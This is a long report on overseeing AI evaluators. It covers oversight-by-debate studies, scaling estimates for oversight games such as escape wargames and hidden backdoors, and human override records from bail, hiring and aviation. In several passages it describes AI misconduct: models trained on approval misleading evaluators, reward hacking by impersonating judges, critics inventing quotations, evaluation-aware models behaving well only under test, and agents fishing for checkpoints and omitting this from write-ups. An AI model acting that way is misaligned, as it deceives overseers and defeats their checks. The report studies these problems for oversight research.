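In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method even closer to deference. They told two models that disagreed to look for the specific point behind the disagreement and let either one change its answer. On expert-level questions, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. One of the two original answers was always correct, so picking one at random would have worked about as well as standard debate. But once the two models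 agree, the judge mostly accepts their answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, whereas two copies of a scheming model could agree on a false answer.

### As the gap in ability grows

An overseer also needs to know whether a method that works today will still work when the AI is much stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this with four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. For each game, they measured how skill at that game increased with a model's general rating, then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher.

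| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a deliberate hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, and the estimate for debate at this gap is barely above that. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

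These figures already assume the best use of intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each succeed 80% of the time give a 64% chance of overall success.

The debate results were partly encouraging because judges improved as their general ability increased, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. The backdoor results were less encouraging, since attackers gained more from greater ability than overseers did. However, this was mostly because stronger models more often wrote working backdoors, not because they hid them better. All the models were playing assigned roles, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a real scheming system would succeed.

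### Models that learn to persuade

The models in these games didn't learn from the judge's decisions, but developers often train models on human approval, which rewards whatever persuades people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects people who check the results. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgments. Nobody told the models to mislead anyone. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

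Training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but hardly changed how often the models were right. Evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. With one of the rewards for question answering, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. Their programs became harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote, but failed on other inputs. More time might have helped the evaluators, but engineers with hundreds of changes to approve are also short of time.

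Debate could counter this by rewarding a second model for exposing the first. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When they trained a model only to win the judge's approval, that approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

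Adding a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. It then stayed near that peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply helped in that case, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models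 to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy improved but the critic won with spurious objections.

Another of their tests bears on the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. A critic trained to classify solutions became accurate, but one trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, so knowing the truth was not enough to convince the judge.

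A judge's mistakes can also multiply when a model learns from them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that for some problems, a few wrong verdicts force the debaters to make several times as many wrong predictions, and that longer training may never remove the excess. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how common such problems are, but it means a developer can't assume that a judge who is wrong 2% of the time will produce a model that is wrong 2% of the time.

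### What being convinced is worth

If an argument convinces the engineer, how much that should count depends on how often the same kind of argument would have convinced them of something false.

When people hear only one side, an argument for a wrong answer seems to persuade them about as often as an argument for the right one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. Some advisers argued for the right answer every time and others never did. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. People could use a track record when they could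 see it, but they couldn't tell from the conversations alone which adviser to trust. Arguing for the right answer gave an adviser an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

Carro and colleagues' consultancy results agree with this. Of the 34 people who changed their minds after hearing one side, 16 moved to the right answer. An overseer therefore learns very little from being convinced by a single model's case, and should rely instead on what they know about the model's record.

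People's conviction is more reliable after a debate. Of the 83 people who changed their answer after reading one, 58 (70%) moved to the right answer. Carro and colleagues also found that 75% of the judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, about a quarter of the total, were right. The figure for all judgments was 61%, but 75% is still low for people who felt almost certain.

This record is also poor compared with that of the hospital's evaluator. Suppose the evaluator rates a change as safe, and such ratings are right 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. The engineer then reads a debate and becomes convinced that the change is faulty. If such convictions are right three times in four, and the engineer's errors are independent of the evaluator's, the odds that the change is safe fall to about 6 to 1. The engineer should still believe the change is probably safe, but the chance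 of a fault has risen from 5% to about 14%, which is a good reason to restore a backup before approving the change.

The debate may also give the engineer claims to check, which is better than merely being convinced. If a debater names the line that deletes the old backup, the engineer can read that line and see what comes before it. This works even if the debater is dishonest, as long as the engineer checks the claim and doesn't assume that the debaters have mentioned every fault.

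The question of which patient should get the last bed has no such line to read. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their study because a change of mind on one of them wouldn't show that anyone's judgment had improved. Likewise, an overseer who has a firm opinion after a debate about the bed can't tell from that whether their judgment has improved, and can't use the 75% figure to decide how much to trust the opinion.

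## Field records of people accepting or overriding machine judgments

Most people in these experiments answered questions outside their own work, and little depended on their answers. Professionals have worked with mechanical predictions for about a century, and their records show what happens when people who know a job well accept or reject a prediction that affects someone's life.

### Formulas and clinicians

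In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tested a simple way to predict which prisoners would do well on parole. For each of 3,000 Illinois offenders, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

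In the 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of statistical methods with informal human judgment. The statistical method did at least as well in every one, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They also summarised a meta-analysis of 136 studies, which Grove and other colleagues published in full in 2000. The studies covered predictions about health and behaviour, from medical diagnoses to parole violations. Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. They found that 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the clinicians.

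In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did they have less. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' first-year university grades after reading personality tests and an eight-page form and interviewing each student. An equation using only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. Experience and professional training made almost no difference across the 136 studies, and the 8 that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those 8 to chance and the clinicians' extra information.

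People still contributed a great deal to some of the formulas. A 1941 study of 343 patients with schizophrenia used a scale to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for roughly 81% of them and the psychiatric staff for 45%. But many of the scale's 30 items were a psychiatrist's impressions from examining the patient. The staff observed patients well enough for the scale to work, but were much worse at combining their observations into a prediction. An overseer may likewise do more good by giving a model information it has missed than by overruling it.

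These studies compared a clinician working alone with a formula used alone. They are strong evidence about which to believe when nothing else is known, but they don't test whether a clinician who has seen the formula's answer can pick out its mistakes.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula, and gave an example that researchers still use. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Someone who knows this should ignore the formula, because it has no information about the leg and hardly anyone in the data behind it had a broken one.

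The broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the formula. Anyone can confirm it, it almost settles the question, and the formula plainly left it out. Lange's exception covers any reason that a system plausibly did not consider, without requiring that the reason be easy to confirm or nearly decisive. A friend who thinks the professor looked tired at lunch also has information that the formula lacks, but it is much weaker evidence about the evening.

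Meehl worried that clinicians would treat too many cases as broken legs. Suppose the formula is right on 900 of 1,000 evenings. Someone who overrides it only for ten real broken legs raises that to 910. If they also override it on 100 evenings when the professor looked tired, and are right on only 20 of those, the total falls to 850. Letting people override the formula improves decisions only if enough of their overrides are like the broken leg.

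### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Between 2016 and 2020, bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States overrode an algorithm nearly 7,000 times. The judges decided which defendants to release before trial, and the law let them consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. The algorithm scored that risk from facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges. The judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

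It is hard to tell how many of these overrides were mistakes, because defendants in jail can't miss court, and court records don't show what they would have done if released. Suppose the algorithm would release 100 defendants and a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 who go free, 16 miss court or are arrested again. If the judge chose the 20 more or less at random, about 4 of them would also have missed court or been rearrested, so the algorithm's policy would have led to 20 cases of misconduct. If the judge picked out the most dangerous 20, perhaps 15 of them would have done so, and the policy would have led to 31 cases.

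This selection problem can make a set of records almost useless. Angelova and colleagues calculated that if they assumed only that somewhere between none and all of the detained defendants would have behaved badly if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

They got a much better answer because cases reached judges more or less at random, depending on who was on shift. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, so the researchers could see what such defendants do when free. They extended the trend across stricter and more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given score. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge wouldn't look worse just for releasing more people.

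On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They had no more years of experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Their success seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm didn't. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another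 defendant who had been on release and faced a new charge of serious violence.

Every judge received the same kind of report, which included facts the algorithm ignored, and usually decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. So the successful minority did better because they could tell which of the extra facts mattered, not simply because they knew more. This supports total-evidence weighing for some people and preemptive deference for most of their colleagues.

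A court would struggle to turn that into a rule because it doesn't know which judges are in the minority. The judges in the study averaged about 600 cases each, and the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to identify the good ones. An engineer who overrides an evaluator thirty times a year leaves far less evidence, and confidence and seniority are poor substitutes for it.

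How often people follow an algorithm is also weak evidence of how well they judge it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes badly if an algorithm recommended it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

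### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers have a similar problem with missing outcomes, because they can't see how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated 48% of applicants green (the most promising), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training.

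Introducing the test increased how long workers stayed by about 25%, even though managers could overrule it. But managers who overruled it more often tended to hire people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. After adjusting for the mix of applicants and the number of jobs, they found that a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Managers who rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) hired people who stayed roughly 15% longer than the hires of managers who often made them (the 90th).

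Good managers might make more exceptions because they see weaker green applicants. To test this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired in a later one. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. When the manager had chosen a red first, the greens stayed 14% longer than the red and the yellows 12% longer. The managers also don't seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers, since exceptions didn't detectably raise output at the firms that measured it.

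Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, a weakness the bail study doesn't have. Some apparent exceptions may therefore be cases where the green applicants turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at managers who had at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. They also warn that managers may add more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The managers in the study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

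Both studies are consistent with the laboratory finding that people tend to do better with a more accurate system's advice than without it, but would do better still if they followed it more closely. They also show what an organisation has to record. The hospital may find out who was right when its engineer passes a change that the evaluator rejected, but not when the engineer blocks a change that the evaluator rated safe, because that change never goes live. A log of the outcomes of live changes would therefore reveal only some of the engineer's mistakes. The hospital can fill this gap more easily than a court can, by running a sample of the blocked changes on its spare machine.

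### Two authorities over Überlingen

Unlike the judges and managers, who had time to think about each case, the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 had seconds to choose between a machine's instruction and a person's on the night of July 1, 2002. Their flight from Moscow to Barcelona was on a collision course with a DHL cargo Boeing 757 over Überlingen, Germany. Both planes carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. It told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend at almost the same time.

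The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. They collided about half a minute after the Tupolev's crew acknowledged the controller. The accident killed all 71 people on board the two planes, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's page *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller over TCAS. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the pilots' guide to TCAS called it a backup to air traffic control. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, also criticised ambiguous international rules and the controller's employer, Skyguide, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The investigators concluded that the planes would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation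 Organization changed its rules so that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's. Japan had asked for the same change after two of its airliners nearly collided in 2001.

Under Lange's account, a conflict between two reliable authorities is a reason to hold back and reconsider. That is good advice for a doctor with a second opinion, but the Tupolev's crew had no time to follow it. They needed a rule chosen beforehand, and several features of the problem make it sensible for that rule to be preemptive.

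The most important is coordination. The two TCAS units agree on opposite manoeuvres, so each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows theirs. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would probably have passed safely below. Either authority could have kept the planes apart if both crews had followed it. A crew that weighed the evidence carefully and chose the controller could still have died because the other crew had weighed it differently. Raz thinks a directive can create a reason to comply in cases like this. That reason would exist even if TCAS were no better informed than a controller.

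TCAS had better information than the controller about what mattered. It measures the other plane's position directly, whereas the controller relied on radar that updated every few seconds, and didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. TCAS also performs one narrow task, which engineers can test in millions of simulated encounters. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, and nobody suspects the system of having aims of its own.

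According to FlightGlobal, the BFU wrote that the design of TCAS allows only one response to an instruction, which is to follow it, even against a controller's orders. But international procedures let pilots depart from the instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, as it might if the plane were about to stall. This exception works like Raz's exception for clear mistakes.

Few of an AI evaluator's verdicts have these features. The engineer usually has a day to run a test restore, nobody else's safety depends on an instant response, and a mistaken verdict of "safe" can destroy records. The comparison works better for a monitor that halts every backup job as soon as it detects corrupted files. Staff would have only minutes to act, a false alarm would cause only a short delay, and one engineer who kept a job running could overwrite the good copies that the others were trying to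 protect. A hospital could reasonably tell its staff to obey that monitor first and investigate afterwards.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Pilots practise in simulators for failures of automatic systems, but doctors who use AI in their daily work may get no similar practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors had lost skill at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the colon. The AI marks suspicious areas on the video during the examination. After it was introduced, doctors used it in some examinations but not others.

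In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. HMP Global Learning Network gives the likely range for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, doctors working without AI would have missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand after its introduction.

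The groups of patients may have differed, because nobody assigned them at random to the periods before and after AI was introduced, or to examinations with and without it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain. In examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the rate before AI was introduced. If the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, AI should have raised the rate, unless the doctors had become worse even with its help. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might explain the fall. One possible factor is workload, since the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period.

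By contrast, an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from this kind of AI over time. The Polish result is therefore a reason to watch for a loss of skill, but it does not prove that AI caused one.

If the loss is real, it undermines deference in a way that a record of accurate verdicts won't show. A hospital may rely on an AI because doctors are there to catch its mistakes, and that reliance may then make them worse at catching them. Their decline would even look like further support for relying on the AI, because an AI that stayed exactly as accurate would outperform them by more each year.

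An overseer can guard against losing skill by doing some cases unaided, which provides practice and shows whether the skill is fading. The drawback of working unaided is much more serious in some jobs than in others. A doctor who leaves the AI off may miss a growth it would have marked, while an engineer who reviews a change before opening the evaluator's report loses only a little time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

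An overseer needs much less skill if they can check an answer without being able to produce it. Mathematics now has a way to do this on a large scale. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

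Three withdrawals out of 722 don't show that the model is right 99.6% of the time, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully in a day. The three withdrawals also came from a single failure, which is a warning for anyone who builds on results they have accepted on trust.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did (Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). A Lean file contains a precise statement of a theorem and its proof. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

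Checking a proof with a kernel removes most of the need to defer. Someone who runs the check doesn't need to know how often the model is right, how it found the proof or what its goals were, because the same rules apply whether the model is honest or scheming. The kernel checks the entire proof, whereas the random checks in Zhang and colleagues' method leave some chance that a false claim will pass. Mathematicians can therefore have very good grounds for believing a result even if they couldn't have found the argument and perhaps can't follow it.

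They do have to check what the result is. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and that Lean accepts as a meaningful statement, but it is false because whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean's kernel would accept a trivial proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

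The Lean statement may also be accurate but cover less than the paper does. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that Xena Project counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. Its code proves a corollary from later in the paper, which is an achievement in itself, but it does not prove the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

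A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read a theorem's statement easily, but this becomes hard when the statement depends on long definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. People would need to read about 5,600 of those lines, far less than the proof itself, to check the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Xena Project's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

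The other questions about a Lean file are more mechanical. Someone has to run the check, which can take a very large computer. Anthropic's formal proof of *Fermat's Last Theorem* has 13 million lines. Xena Project's author tried to check it on a computer that ran out of memory, and declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 500 gigabytes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the remaining two questions: whether the proof uses only the axioms it should, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. The axioms matter because a file could assume the difficult part instead of proving it. Lean will print the list of axioms on request.

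A second kernel is useful because the first may have bugs. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have been very effective at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them. Under close human supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote one of the four and a proof that the kernel's method is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the proof isn't wholly independent evidence. Lean's developers then used AI to translate the new kernel into another programming language, because the same bug is very unlikely to affect the software underlying both versions.

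Programmers can use the same method on software. The hospital could ask a model to prove that the backup program never deletes an old backup until the new one opens without an error. If the kernel accepted the proof, the engineer could stop worrying about the order of deletion. But an empty file might open without an error too, so the engineer would have to notice that the new backup must contain all the patients' records, and ask for a proof of that instead.

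## Tests of AI evaluators: accuracy, shared errors and stated reasons

Few AI verdicts come with a proof, so an overseer usually has to judge an evaluator by how it did on cases with known answers. Suppose the hospital gives its evaluator 300 old changes that deleted files, and the evaluator judges every one correctly. An evaluator that makes mistakes fairly often could also get that score, so the engineer can't conclude from the score alone that the evaluator can handle deletions unsupervised.

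### What a perfect score rules out

If the evaluator's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors on n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. An evaluator with an error rate above 3/n would therefore get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. After a perfect score, 3/n is thus an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

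For 300 changes without an error, the bound is 1%. That is only just low enough for the engineer to approve a change if losing the records would be a hundred times as bad as a delay. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 changes without an error, which would take the hospital almost 58 years at ten changes a week. The developer would have replaced the model long before then. One mistake in 300 changes raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 474 changes in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1%.

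The chance that the error rate is below 1% also depends on what the engineer believed before the test, so the bound doesn't quite mean that this chance is 95%. An engineer who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would end up 95% confident of almost the same bound, but one with good reason to distrust the evaluator should end up less confident.

The hospital also has to test the evaluator on faulty changes, because the error it fears most is the evaluator passing one. To show that the evaluator misses fewer than 1% of faults, the hospital needs about 300 faulty changes. If one change in 20 is faulty, it would have to check about 6,000 changes to find that many. It could plant faults in sound programs instead, but these may be easier to spot than the ones that programmers and AI agents make by accident.

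### Different cases and recognisable tests

A bound on an evaluator's error rate from one mix of cases can be badly wrong for another. Say the hospital tests the evaluator on 3,000 changes of every kind, including 30 that delete files, and it makes no errors. The bound is 0.1% for changes overall but about 10% for deletions, because the test included only 30. The hospital then moves its records to new storage, and deletions rise from 1% of changes to 40%. An evaluator that misjudged 9% of deletions and nothing else would have had about a 6% chance of passing the test without an error. It would now misjudge about 3.6% of all changes, 36 times the overall bound.

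Training can also shift the mix. If a developer rewards the agent that writes the changes for winning this evaluator's approval, the agent may learn to write the kinds of fault that the evaluator misses, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to write programs whose faults people missed.

The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort.

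Apollo Research has published examples of models reasoning in this way. One model, working on an impossible coding task, considered whether hidden tests would check for tampering. Another, told not to use code for intermediate calculations, reasoned that people would see if it did, so it had better obey. A test would have recorded that as a pass, but the model's reason for obeying would no longer apply if it thought nobody was looking.

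The engineer could correct for this by discarding the tests that a model recognised as tests. If a model behaved well in 3,000 tests and recognised 41% of them, 1,770 would remain, and the bound would rise from 0.10% to 0.17%. This correction is probably too small, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The tests it doesn't recognise may also be the milder ones, since an easy opportunity to do serious harm often looks contrived.

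Recognising a test isn't evidence of bad intentions, because an honest model would behave the same way whether it recognised one or not. But a perfect score doesn't show whether a model is honest or behaves well only when it recognises a test. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The hospital can avoid much of the problem by testing the evaluator on live work. It could wait until the evaluator has given its verdicts, then pick a few changes at random and restore their backups in full. Nothing in those changes could reveal the test, because nobody has picked them yet when the evaluator reads them. This method measures ordinary errors well but is much weaker against rare, deliberate ones. An evaluator that lied about one change in 1,000 would go undetected in a random sample of 300 about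 74% of the time.

In June 2026, the specialist tester METR said that it did not consider any of its time-horizon figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement (METR, 2026). It concluded from scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR's testing focused on capability rather than alignment, so even robust figures would not have shown whether the model shared its overseers' aims.

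### From work that people can check to work that they can't

Overseers also need to know whether a model's skill at checkable work carries over to questions that have no answer key and where mistakes can't be undone. Research is a useful test case because experts can judge it but need a lot of time to do so.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The papers' authors graded its answers as if they were reviewing for a leading conference. They scored one answer 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

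The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they were much worse at deciding what the experiments showed. They gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The sample is tiny. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. But when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions, it failed for much the same reasons.

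People also find it hard to guess which of a model's skills go together. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. An overseer who expected the same would have trusted the agents too little on engineering, where they did well.

Each agent could also send drafts to a second AI agent for review, which saw only the paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later considered most serious, but mixed them with minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. For the same reason, the hospital can't learn much from testing its evaluator on faulty changes unless it also includes sound ones.

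The agents also tried three outside review tools. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting that tool on its own.

An agent's account of its own work can be even worse evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a better way of training models. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

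Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a good score. If a method's score varies by about a point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method is useless. Fable 5's transcript described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Anyone could have confirmed the scores and still drawn the wrong conclusion because they didn't know how many runs there had been.

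Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating in their agents' logs and code and found no significant cases. The agents mostly made the opposite mistake, dropping attractive claims in favour of negative results. So an overseer shouldn't assume that every write-up is exaggerated, but they need the logs to check whether a particular one is.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which belong to the same family as the model whose work they rate. It is also hard to check, because no later event will settle whether Claude or a person led a project.

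If the same model rated both months, it must rarely have mistaken human-led work for Claude's in February, because it reported that Claude led only 1% of the work that month. But people and Claude may have shared more of the work by August, which would make the rating harder. If the rater by then credited Claude with 10% of human-led work and recognised 90% of the work Claude led, a reported share of 26% would mean a true share of 20%. The ratings are therefore better evidence of rapid growth than of the exact share.

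Outside evidence points in the same direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. This estimate can't confirm the 26% because it measures speed. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company. They could test the ratings directly by rating a random sample of projects before seeing the models' assessments.

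An overseer can extend an evaluator's record to harder questions by paying for a few expensive checks, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but a few checks establish little. If experts graded 30 of the evaluator's answers and found no errors, its error rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. If the question were which patient should get the last bed, the grades would show only how often the evaluator agreed with the experts.

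### Second opinions from other models

An overseer who doubts one evaluator can easily ask another, but the second opinion is much less useful if both models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random picking.

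Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The hospital could therefore buy models from two companies and still not get two independent opinions.

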